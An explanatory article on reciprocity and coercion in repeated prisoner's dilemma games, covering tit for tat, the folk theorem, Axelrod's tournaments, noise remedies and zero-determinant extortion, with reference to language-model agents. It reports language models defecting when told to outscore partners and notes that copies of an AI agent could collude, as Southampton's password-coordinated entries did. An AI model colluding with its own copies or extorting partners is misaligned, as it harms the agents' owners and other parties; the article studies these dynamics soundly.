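# Reciprocity and coercion between AI agents in repeated games: when trusting first pays

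## Repeated games, reciprocity and coercion

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times, and each knows what the other did before. Game theorists have used such games since the 1950s to model the arms budgets of rival states, price setting between two firms, and other dealings in which one side can later reward or punish what the other does. Researchers now also have language-model agents play them. These agents are large language models that choose moves, send messages or use tools on their own to pursue a goal.

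An agent in a repeated game has two broad ways of getting a good result from its partner. It can cooperate from the start and then treat the partner as the partner treats it, which game theorists call direct reciprocity, or it can press for better terms with threats, extortion or force. Which works better depends on the game and the partner. It also depends on whether success means outscoring the partner or getting a high score, since a player can do the first without the second.

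### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

Most of the theory rests on one small game. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an early experiment with it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, when they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession. The story about prisoners came afterwards, from Albert Tucker, who according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) wanted to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and score as follows, with the row player's points first:

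| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T = 5 is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R = 3 the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 the punishment for mutual defection, and S = 0 the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defection therefore dominates, meaning it earns more whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

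Taking turns at exploiting each other would not rescue them. It averages 2.5 a round, still less than steady cooperation.

### When cooperation pays against tit for tat

Now let the same two players meet again. After each round there is a chance δ, the continuation probability, that they play another. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1−δ), so δ = 0.9 means ten rounds on average. (Reading δ as a discount on later payoffs gives the same mathematics.)

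Suppose one agent plays tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. The other agent then faces only two situations: its partner is about to cooperate, or its partner is about to defect. A best reply needs only one choice for each situation, which leaves three possible courses of play to compare from the first round.

- Cooperating throughout earns R in every round, an expected total of R/(1−δ) = 3/(1−δ).
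- Defecting throughout earns T once and P ever after, T + δP/(1−δ) = 5 + δ/(1−δ).
- Alternating, with a defection first and a cooperative move next to win tit for tat back, earns T, S, T, S and so on, (T + δS)/(1−δ²) = 5/(1−δ²).

Multiplying the first comparison through by 1−δ shows that cooperation does at least as well as permanent defection when δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P), which is 2/4 or 1/2. Multiplying the second through by 1−δ² shows that cooperation does at least as well as alternation when δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S), which is 2/3. With these payoffs, alternation is therefore harder to deter than permanent defection. At δ = 0.6, permanent defection earns 6.5 and cooperation 7.5, but alternation earns about 7.8. Once δ reaches 2/3, which gives an expected game length of three rounds, no strategy does better against tit for tat than cooperating, so tit for tat is a best reply to itself.

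The alternation condition also weakens the threat of retaliation. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one defects once. The other can retaliate, after which the two take turns defecting and it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or it can let the defection pass and go back to earning 3 a round. This is the same comparison as before, so the player earns less by retaliating whenever δ is above 2/3. Tit for tat is therefore not in general "subgame perfect", meaning that it is not a best reply from every point the game might reach. A player who recalculates each round would forgive, and a partner who foresaw this would have less to fear from defecting. A program that simply executes tit for tat avoids this problem because it retaliates without recalculating.

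### The trouble with a known last round

The derivation assumed that another round is always possible. If both players know the game will last exactly ten rounds, the argument for cooperating fails. In round ten, there are no later rounds for their choices to affect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can then change round ten, so they defect in round nine as well, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning is called backward induction, and it applies equally to a game of a hundred rounds.

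Backward induction is logically sound, but it has been a poor predictor of how people play. People in long games of fixed length play much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. One explanation, proposed by David Kreps and colleagues in 1982, is that the induction works only if each player is certain that the other is rational, and certain that the other is certain too. If a player thinks the partner might be playing tit for tat, it can be worth cooperating until close to the end.

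Cooperation between language models has so far unravelled even less than cooperation between people. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, had five models play each other and themselves under the payoffs above, and in one treatment told them that the game would last exactly ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round of every game, while GPT-5 defected only in the tenth. The first four could have scored more by defecting in the last round, since that earns more points whatever the partner does. Newer models may well reason further back from the last round, in which case a fixed deadline would threaten cooperation between them.

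### The folk theorem

When a game has no known end, patience can sustain cooperation. Unfortunately, it can also sustain many other outcomes. This general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) sets out the older versions and proves a stronger one.

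The theorem uses each player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest score the other player can hold them to when they reply as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because a partner who always defects can hold a player down to 1, and defecting guarantees a player at least that much. For any pair of average payoffs that some mixture of the four outcomes can produce and that gives each player more than 1, the repeated game has an equilibrium with exactly those averages if δ is close enough to one.

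In James Friedman's proof for cases like this one, the players follow a pattern that yields the desired averages, and if either departs from it, both defect for ever. A player who departs gains a few points once but then loses its margin above 1 in every later round, and if it is patient enough, the loss is larger. The punishment is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round. The punishment can also be temporary. In the two-player proof by Fudenberg and Maskin, each player keeps the other from earning more than the floor for a set number of rounds after a deviation.

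The theorem doesn't require the averages to be equal. Suppose player A repeatedly cooperates for two rounds and defects in the third, while B always cooperates. A gets 3, 3 and 5, an average of 11/3, and B gets 3, 3 and 0, an average of 2. Both averages beat the 1 they would get from mutual defection, so the threat of mutual defection can sustain the pattern. B doesn't need to be extremely patient. B is most tempted to defect in the round just before A's defection, and at δ = 3/4 B can then expect about 8.1 points from going along and exactly 8 from defecting and facing mutual defection afterwards, so a self-interested B goes along.

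The same arrangement with A and B's roles swapped is also an equilibrium, as are mutual cooperation and permanent defection. If A and B each insist on the larger share, both end up with a payoff of 1. The theorem identifies which arrangements could last once in place, but not which one two agents will reach.

A dialogue on the forum LessWrong, *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, takes the point to an extreme. A hundred prisoners each set a dial between 30 and 100 degrees, and the temperature for everyone is the average of the dials. Everyone sets 99. If anyone goes lower, all of them set 100 in the next round. A lone rebel who turns down to 30 cools the place by 0.69 degrees for one round and heats it by a full degree in the next, so nobody rebels, although every prisoner would prefer 30. Commenters objected that this arrangement is fragile, because two prisoners who held out together at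 30 would get 98.6 degrees even under full punishment, and others would presumably join them. The objection is fair, and it shows a limit of Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone.

The same dialogue also discusses weapons. Suppose players gain a move that badly hurts the partner and also hurts the player who uses it somewhat. The lowest payoff a player can receive in a sustainable arrangement then falls. Mutual cooperation was already sustainable in the prisoner's dilemma, so the new move mostly makes worse arrangements sustainable too.

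### Threat, extortion and force

Writers on coercion have used the word in a narrow and a wide sense. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, used the narrow sense, which distinguishes coercion from brute force. A side using brute force takes what it wants by overcoming the other's strength, whereas coercion depends on the other side's decision to yield. The victim has to know what the coercer wants, expect harm if it refuses, and believe that yielding will prevent that harm; the violence "has to be avoidable by accommodation". A threat is therefore most successful when the coercer never carries it out.

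Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis is also narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises it: one party coerces another only if it makes a credible claim that some act will have bad consequences, and the other refrains from the act at least partly for that reason. On this account, a threat that the target ignores would only be attempted coercion. Older writers, from Aquinas onwards, also counted direct force, and J. R. Lucas in 1966 treated imprisonment as the standard case. The wider sense is more useful for software agents, since an agent with the right permissions may be able to shut down a rival's program without asking it for anything. Coercion in this sense means using threats of harm, extortion or force to get a partner to accept worse terms.

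A threat is a conditional announcement, such as "do this or I will hurt you", so it needs a channel for messages or at least some way of being understood. Extortion in a repeated game needs no words because the extorter builds the demand into its pattern of play, as A did above, and the partner discovers that it does best by going along. A gained 8/3 over the mutual-defection score of 1, while B gained 1. Strategies worked out in 2012 can fix such a ratio of gains in advance, whatever the partner does. Force removes the partner's choice. Players in the prisoner's dilemma always keep both options, so results from the game are relevant to threats and extortion but much less to force.

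By Schelling's test, tit for tat looks like a coercer. It answers defection with harm that the partner can foresee and can avoid by cooperating. But it differs from a coercer in three ways. It opens with cooperation, so the partner does not have to give in to end a punishment already under way. It holds out for an equal share, 3 each. And it stops punishing as soon as the partner cooperates, whereas B in the example cooperates in every round and still gets 0 in every third round. The punishment is also mild. As a character in the LessWrong dialogue observes, tit for tat only withholds a favour, and defecting is already in a player's self-interest in any single round.

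This definition of coercion depends mostly on the demand for an equal share, which raises a philosophical difficulty. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* points out that accounts in Nozick's tradition typically judge coercion against a baseline, the victim's situation beforehand. B gets 2 points a round. That is one more than under mutual defection, so A might call the arrangement a generous offer, but it is one less than under mutual cooperation. The word "worse" in the definition therefore applies only if the baseline is mutual cooperation, the equal terms that were open to both. Anyone who thinks that players start out entitled to nothing above mutual defection will consider the arrangement hard bargaining rather than extortion.

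B can also respond by playing tit for tat. Against A's pattern of two cooperative moves and a defection, this soon leads to a cycle in which each player averages 8/3. A then earns less than the 3 it would get if both always cooperated, so extortion benefits A only against a partner that gives in.

### Trusting first and signing first

A *trust-first* strategy is one that opens with cooperation, makes no threat, and bases its later moves on what the partner does. Examples include tit for tat, generous tit for tat, which forgives some defections, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. Unconditional cooperation is not trust-first, because its moves don't depend on the partner's.

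David Hume and Thomas Hobbes both wrote about the risk of going first. Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain if they helped each other, but whoever helps first can't make the other return the help, so both harvest alone and lose grain. Hobbes thought that the first to perform a contract has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak a bond, unless some power can compel performance. Both had in mind dealings with no later rounds at stake. Repetition provides some of the missing assurance, and it limits the loss. Against a partner who always defects, tit for tat loses one point, P−S, in the first round and nothing after that.

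*Sign-first* applies the same approach to agreements. An agent commits before the other side does, then responds to what the other side does. The phrase is descriptive and has no settled meaning in game theory. How much the first signer risks depends on the terms. A promise that binds at once exposes the signer to the risk Hobbes described. A contract that takes effect only when both have signed carries very little risk, though it still shows the other side what the first signer is willing to accept.

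### Four meanings of "outperform"

Suppose a population contains only tit for tat and permanent defection, and its members meet at random for matches of ten rounds. The programs do not know when a match will end. Each row of the table gives a strategy's total score:

| | Against tit for tat | Against permanent defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Permanent defection** | 14 | 10 |

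If outperforming means scoring more than the opponent, permanent defection is the better strategy. It beats tit for tat by 14 to 9, and no opponent can outscore it. Tit for tat can at best draw a match, because it never defects more often than its opponent has. Pal and colleagues call strategies "rival" if they never score less than their opponent, and "partner" if they fully cooperate with a copy of themselves and give no opponent a reason to deviate. When they told the five models to try to get more points than the other agent, four switched to always defecting. Two agents that responded this way would each earn 1 point a round and tie.

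A second meaning is a high average score across many partners. When the two strategies are equally common, tit for tat averages 19.5 points a match and permanent defection averages 12, even though tit for tat wins no matches. Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the early 1980s, which made tit for tat famous, ranked strategies by this measure.

A third measure is the joint payoff. Two tit-for-tat players produce 60 points, a mixed pair 23 and two defectors 20. Extortion lowers the joint payoff only slightly. The three-round cycle in which A exploits B yields 17/3 points a round for the pair, against 6 for full cooperation. Most of the harm is in how the points are divided, which B's owner would notice but someone running both agents hardly would.

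The last meaning is that a strategy spreads through a population. Replicator dynamics, a model of selection, multiplies each strategy's share in every generation by its score divided by the population's average score. Starting from half and half, tit for tat rises to about 62 per cent after one generation, and its lead grows as its members meet each other more often. The result depends on the starting mix. If tit for tat has a share x of the population, it outscores permanent defection when 30x + 9(1−x) is greater than 14x + 10(1−x), which means x must be above 1/17. Below that share, the reciprocators meet each other too rarely to make up the point they lose to each defector, and they die out. Longer matches lower the threshold. Adding a third strategy, such as unconditional cooperators whom the defectors can exploit, means the calculation has to be redone.

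## Axelrod's tournaments and the problem of mistakes

In 1979 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, invited researchers to write programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and played the programs against one another. He thought there was little useful advice in the literature on how to play the game well, partly because most laboratory experiments had studied people who were new to it. His two tournaments made tit for tat famous, and much of the case for trusting first is still based on them.

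### The two tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first tournament, which had fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself, and against a program called RANDOM that cooperated half the time. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. A program's result was its average score per match, where unbroken mutual cooperation earned 600 points and unbroken mutual defection earned 200. Axelrod ran the round robin five times to reduce the effect of chance.

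Tit for tat, Anatol Rapoport's entry, was the simplest program and came first with 504 points. The eight programs that never defected first, or at least not until the last few moves, took the top eight places with scores from 472 to 504. The best of the others scored 401, and RANDOM came last with 276.

Some of the entries that did badly were fairly ingenious. Joss played tit for tat, except that it defected one time in ten after its partner cooperated. Against tit for tat, it first did this on move six. Tit for tat retaliated, Joss retaliated in turn, and the two then alternated defections. Another unprovoked defection by Joss on move 25 led both to defect for the rest of the match. Joss won 241 to 236, but steady cooperation would have given each side 600.

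Downing, a more sophisticated entry, estimated how its partner responded to cooperation and to defection, then chose the best long-run reply. But it initially assumed that partners would not respond at all, so it defected on its first two moves. Most partners punished it, and it finished tenth. Axelrod calculated that it would have won by a large margin if it had initially assumed that partners were responsive. Tit for two tats, which defects only after its partner defects twice in a row, would also have won. Axelrod had mailed it to the contestants as a sample program, but nobody entered it.

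*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a second tournament with 62 entries, all from people who had seen Axelrod's analysis of the first. This time the players did not know when a match would end. Axelrod set the chance of ending at 0.00346 after each move, then drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. Tit for tat won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs never defected first, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen.

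Tit for two tats came 24th, because some contestants had submitted programs designed to exploit forgiving ones. One of these, Tester, defected on the first move. If its partner ever retaliated, Tester cooperated and then played tit for tat. Otherwise, it soon began defecting every other move, and because it never defected twice in a row, tit for two tats never retaliated. Tester lowered the scores of the forgiving programs but came only 46th itself, because it didn't gain enough from them to make up for its poor results against other programs.

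### Four properties

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It is *nice*, his word for never defecting first. It *retaliates* at once, which was enough to make Tester back down. It *forgives* as soon as the partner cooperates again. Grim trigger, an entry in the first tournament, was also nice but never forgave, and it finished near the bottom of the nice strategies with 473 points. Finally, tit for tat is *clear*, so a partner can soon learn how it plays and that cooperating is the best reply. Downing did learn this, and the two earned 597 points each.

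The evidence is strongest for niceness, which had a correlation of 0.58 with score in the second tournament. The evidence for clarity is weaker. Short programs did no better on average than long ones, although length is an imperfect measure of how easily a partner can understand a program's behaviour.

Axelrod also ran the entries of the second tournament through many generations of replicator dynamics. Tit for tat kept its lead throughout. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about two hundred generations while there were still weak programs to exploit. As those died out, its score fell, and it was extinct by the thousandth generation.

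### Winning without beating anyone

Tit for tat achieved all this without outscoring a single partner. A five-round match against constant defection shows how it loses, with each move followed by the points it earned:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | C, 0 | D, 1 | D, 1 | D, 1 | D, 1 | 4 |
| **Constant defection** | D, 5 | D, 1 | D, 1 | D, 1 | D, 1 | 9 |

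The five-point margin is typical. Tit for tat repeats its partner's moves one round late, so the partner can finish with at most one more defection than tit for tat, and only by defecting in the last round. That extra defection is worth T−S, or 5 points. Every match therefore ends either tied or with tit for tat exactly five points behind, as in its match with Joss.

These small losses matter little in a tournament because tit for tat earns far more from partners that cooperate with it, as in the earlier example of a population that included permanent defectors.

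In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reranked Axelrod's first tournament by matches won, and tit for tat came last. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.) The rankings by points and by wins were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10. In a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45. They argue that Axelrod never justified his choice of total points. But total points is the natural measure for players who care about their own points, and the prisoner's dilemma is only a dilemma for such players. A player who cares only about the difference between the two scores has no reason to cooperate.

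They also tested the tournament's format by dividing the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way, sending the winner of each group to a three-way final, and counting who won. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11 per cent of the tournaments, while the entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30 per cent and the program originally in sixth place won 25 per cent. Both scored 600 points to tit for tat's 595 when they played it, which is what happens when the two sides cooperate for 198 rounds and the rival defects in the last two. Finalists were nearly always nice, so they cooperated with each other almost to the end, and a few points from the last moves probably decided the result. That advantage depends on knowing which round is last and would vanish in matches that end at random, so the result is less damaging to tit for tat than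 it first looks.

The payoffs matter more. Rapoport and colleagues propose a version in which each player earns 1 point for mutual cooperation and loses 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gains 200 and the cooperator loses 200. A single defection could then wipe out the gains from a long run of cooperation, and they conjecture that tit for tat might not win. That seems likely in short matches. Under those payoffs, tit for tat is a best reply to itself only if δ, the chance of another round, is at least 199/201 by the conditions derived earlier, which means an expected match of about a hundred rounds. With Axelrod's payoffs, an expected match of three rounds is enough.

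### How much the field mattered

A strategy's average score depends on whom it meets, and a few opponents can decide a tournament. In Axelrod's first tournament, tit for tat beat Tideman and Chieruzzi's program by 61 points over fifteen matches. Against the ninth-placed program, tit for tat scored 597 and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 310. Without that opponent, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program would have finished ahead of tit for tat.

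The second tournament gives a firmer result, because the contestants' original code has survived. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used it to repeat the tournament 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, which had originally come third, won 31 per cent. It was a more elaborate tit for tat with routines for escaping from alternating and mutual defection. The original runner-up dropped to twelfth. Knight and colleagues had corrected a counter in its code that did not reset between matches, but they could not establish whether the bug had affected the 1980 results.

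Programs in the field cooperated in 75 per cent of moves on average, and many contestants, knowing that tit for tat had won before, had written programs that would cooperate with it. Knight and colleagues then added newcomers from a library of 209 other strategies. With one to four newcomers, in nearly 79 million combinations, tit for tat won between 61 and 85 per cent of the time. With all 209 added, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth, and tit for tat finished below it. Tit for tat is therefore hard to beat among programs written with it in mind, but only decent in a more varied field.

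### Entries that colluded

In 2004, the organisers of a twentieth-anniversary tournament allowed researchers to enter several programs each. A group at the University of Southampton entered four teams of 28, half of the 223 programs. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains how the teams worked. Each program opened with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. A team member that recognised its leader cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the member nothing. Members always defected against strangers to keep rival scores down.

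The plan worked, and the Southampton leaders took the first three places in the league with standard rules. The best of them scored 117,057 points. The best outsider, grim trigger, scored 100,611, according to Slany and Kienreich in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Grim trigger probably did so well because half the field always defected against strangers, and it cooperated with them for only one round before defecting back. Slany and Kienreich, who were rivals with a similar plan, had submitted more than 10,000 copies of a helper program, but the organisers admitted only one. They also proved that no general procedure can decide whether a set of programs is colluding.

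The winning leader itself played tit for tat against anyone who did not know the password, so accounts that call this the defeat of tit for tat are misleading. The leader beat the other reciprocators because it and its helpers had the same owner. A helper gains nothing by letting its leader exploit it, and a program playing for its own score would stop. But one person can easily run many copies of an AI agent, and nothing in the prisoner's dilemma then prevents some copies from sacrificing their scores for another.

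### Strategies trained to win

Programs that nobody had designed by hand posed a more direct challenge. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used evolutionary and similar search methods to train strategies for a high total score against a large collection of opponents. They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds to a match. Trained strategies took the top eleven places, and tit for tat did not win once.

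The best of the trained strategies was a table that chooses a move based on the partner's first two moves and both players' last two moves. It averaged 2.955 points a round. The trained strategies had an advantage because they had practised against many of the same opponents, and their lead would probably shrink against new ones. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that simple programs are best.

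The trained strategies still had a lot in common with tit for tat. The best performers never defected first, retaliated quickly, and won few matches. The top scorer beat about 48 of its 175 opponents, while constant defection beat about 162 but did not come near the top on points. Training for points did not produce extortion strategies.

The trained strategies were less forgiving towards weak partners. One of them bases each move only on the previous round. If its partner defected while it cooperated, it cooperates about half the time, but if it defected while its partner cooperated, it always defects again. A partner that defects once and then always cooperates may therefore face defection for the rest of the match. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, a later Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology study of 195 strategies, similarly found that winners are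 nice and reciprocal, but also clever, adaptable and slightly envious.

### What one mistake does

In Axelrod's tournaments every program made exactly the move it had chosen. Real agents make mistakes. A message gets lost, a tool call fails, or a partner misreads a cooperative act as a hostile one. Game theorists call such errors noise, and tit for tat copes badly with them. Suppose A and B both play tit for tat and A defects by accident in round three:

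| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C |
| **B** | C | C | C | D | C | D |

The two take turns defecting, just as they would after a deliberate defection, and neither program can stop. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake can either make things worse or restore cooperation. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident, both keep defecting until another mistake occurs. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating.

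The long-run average follows from this. Let each move go wrong with a small probability ε. The pair is always in one of three phases: mutual cooperation, alternating defection or mutual defection. A single mistake turns either mutual cooperation or mutual defection into alternation, and it turns alternation into one of the other two with equal chance. Mistakes are equally likely in every phase, so over a long match the pair spends half its time alternating and a quarter in each of the other phases. The average is

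¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Two players who flipped coins would do equally well. The error rate does not change this result, only how soon the average falls. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds, and over a 200-round match the pair averages about 2.46. Axelrod's matches were long enough for this to matter. When Knight and colleagues reran his second tournament with this error rate, average cooperation dropped from 75 to 65 per cent, and tit for tat fell behind Borufsen's program, which finished tenth.

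### Generosity, win-stay lose-shift, and contrition

There are three well-known remedies. The first two are memory-one strategies, whose next move depends only on the last round. Four probabilities of cooperating describe such a strategy completely:

| Last round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
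| **Generous tit for tat** | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Generous tit for tat* forgives a defection with a set probability. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund arrived at it in 1992, when they simulated selection among strategies that respond to the partner's last move and sometimes make errors. As Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reports, tit for tat was not the final winner under these conditions. The best level of forgiveness is the smaller of two numbers:

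min{1 − (T−R)/(R−S), (R−P)/(T−P)}.

Each number is the chance of forgiveness above which one kind of exploitation raises the exploiter's score. Call the chance of forgiveness q, and suppose the match is long. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains T−R immediately, but with probability 1−q loses R−S to retaliation in the next round. The defection gains nothing overall as long as (1−q)(R−S) is at least T−R, which here means that q is at most 1/3. A partner who defects permanently averages qT + (1−q)P a round, which is no more than R as long as q is at most 1/2. So q = 1/3 is as generous as a player can be without inviting exploitation. Grim argued for still more generosity when players are spread out in space.

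*Win-stay, lose-shift*, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and changes it after a bad one (1 or 0). Nowak and Sigmund showed in 1993 that it could outperform tit for tat in simulations with errors. Suppose two such players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by accident. A earns 5, so it defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

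*Contrite tit for tat* accepts punishment for its own unprovoked defections. It tracks whether each player is in good standing, as well as the last moves. A player loses its good standing by defecting against a partner who is in good standing, and regains it by cooperating. If A defects by accident, B retaliates once, and A cooperates instead of hitting back because it has lost its good standing.

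The remedies differ in how many points a pair loses after a mistake. In the next table, each strategy plays a copy of itself, and one player defects once by accident. The loss is how far the pair's combined score falls below the 6 points a round they would otherwise earn.

| | After the mistake | Points lost by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | Alternating defection until the next mistake | 1 per round |
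| **Generous tit for tat** | Alternating defection for two more rounds on average | 3 on average |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | One round of mutual defection | 5 |
| **Contrite tit for tat** | One round of retaliation | 2 |

All three remedies bring the average of such a pair back to nearly 3 when mistakes are rare. For example, when one move in a hundred goes wrong, two generous players average about 2.97 a round.

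### Which remedy suits which partners

Contrition repairs mistakes with the least loss of payoff, but it works only if the player at fault knows that it was at fault. If A cooperates but B sees a defection, B retaliates. A believes it did nothing wrong and retaliates in turn, which starts the same feud as plain tit for tat would. Generosity doesn't require the players to agree about who started it, a considerable advantage for two agents that may read the same event differently.

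Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the three remedies in tournaments, simulated selection and theoretical analysis. They found generous tit for tat highly effective when the partners have not adapted to noise. It breaks the cycle of retaliation, which these partners won't do themselves. When the partners have adapted, contrite tit for tat restores cooperation faster.

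Generosity lowers a player's score against defectors. In a long match against constant defection, tit for tat earns about 1 point a round, as much as the defector, while generous tit for tat earns 2/3 and the defector earns 7/3. In a population of only generous players and constant defectors, the generous players outscore the defectors only once they make up more than a third of it, whereas tit for tat in long matches needs only a very small share. Discover magazine reports the same pattern in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, where nice players could not succeed alone and needed help from stricter ones, which later disappeared.

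Win-stay, lose-shift is weaker still against defectors. It keeps switching back to cooperation and averages half a point a round, while the defector alternates between 5 and 1. The defector's average of 3 is the same as mutual cooperation yields, so with these payoffs the strategy barely deters constant defection. It deters defection better when the reward for mutual cooperation is high enough that 2R exceeds T+P. The strategy does better against unconditional cooperators. After defecting against one by accident, it earns 5 and keeps defecting, whereas generous tit for tat goes straight back to cooperating. This keeps unconditional cooperators from multiplying and becoming easy prey for defectors, though the owner of an exploited agent may not see it as a virtue.

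In mixed fields with a lot of noise, the remedies have a less impressive record. Rogers and colleagues scored eighteen standard strategies against each other, first without errors and then with them, at a rate of around one move in ten:

| Points per round | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 2.647 | 2.245 |
| **Generous tit for tat** | 2.591 | 2.198 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 2.390 | 2.140 |
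| **Constant defection** | 2.175 | 2.278 |

Generosity did not help, and with errors even constant defection did better than all three reciprocal strategies. Several of the eighteen programs chose moves by coin flip or repeated a fixed pattern whatever their partner did, and forgiving such a program only loses points. Gradual won when there were errors. It opens with cooperation but punishes each further defection with a longer series of defections.

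Better judgement of the partner can also help. When Harper and colleagues ran a tournament in which 5 per cent of moves went wrong, a program built to handle errors, which analyses its opponent's behaviour as it plays, won three times out of four. It averaged 2.573 points a round, well below the 2.955 of the best program in the tournament without errors, and it did not win when only 1 per cent of moves went wrong.

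Mistakes helped the Southampton teams most. In simulations by Rogers and colleagues, a leader with two helpers won 36 per cent of tournaments when no moves went wrong and 91 per cent when one move in twenty did. Team members that had recognised each other cooperated whatever happened next, so an accidental defection between them set off no retaliation, while the reciprocators around them lost points by retaliating against each other's accidental defections.

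## Extortion strategies tested on people and language models

Tit for tat holds its partner to an equal score, give or take one defection. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that other simple strategies can force an unequal split, which game theorists had generally assumed was impossible for about thirty years after Axelrod's tournaments. These strategies secure their player a fixed multiple of the partner's gain above mutual defection, whatever the partner does. Against them, a partner that cares only about its own score does best to cooperate in every round. This is the strongest formal case for coercion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

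### Fixing the ratio of gains

Player X uses a memory-one strategy, defined by its four probabilities of cooperating, against player Y in a game long enough that the opening moves don't matter. Press and Dyson's proof relies on a determinant that equals zero, so they called these strategies "zero-determinant". *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a simpler proof that starts from how often X cooperates.

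If X cooperated in the last round and will cooperate in the next with probability p, its chance of cooperating has gone from 1 to p, a change of p−1. If X defected, its chance has gone from 0 to p, a change of p. Over a long game these changes average zero, because a probability stays between 0 and 1 and so can't keep moving in one direction. This is true whatever Y does, although Y's moves influence how often each outcome occurs.

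X can exploit this by making the four changes proportional to some quantity that it wants to average zero. To gain three times as much as Y, it uses its own gain minus three times Y's gain, where a player's gain is its points in the round minus 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Dividing by 26 makes the numbers small enough to serve as changes in probability:

| Last round | Points (X, Y) | X's gain − 3 × Y's gain | X then cooperates with probability |
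|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| **Only Y defected** | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| **Only X defected** | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Since the changes average zero, the third column must average zero too. If s is a player's average score per round, then

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

where χ is the extortion factor, here 3. Y cannot escape this equation by remembering more of the game or by varying its play. The divisor is partly a matter of choice, since any number from 13 upwards keeps all four probabilities between 0 and 1. With χ = 1 and a divisor of 5, the same recipe gives tit for tat, which is therefore the fair member of the family.

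Y can now raise its own score only by raising X's gain three times as much, and its best reply is to always cooperate. In every round, then, either both cooperate or only X defects. If x is the share of rounds in which X cooperates, then x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1−x), which gives x = 7/11. Y earns 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91 points a round, compared with the 1 point it would get from constant defection. X earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73, compared with 3 points under mutual cooperation.

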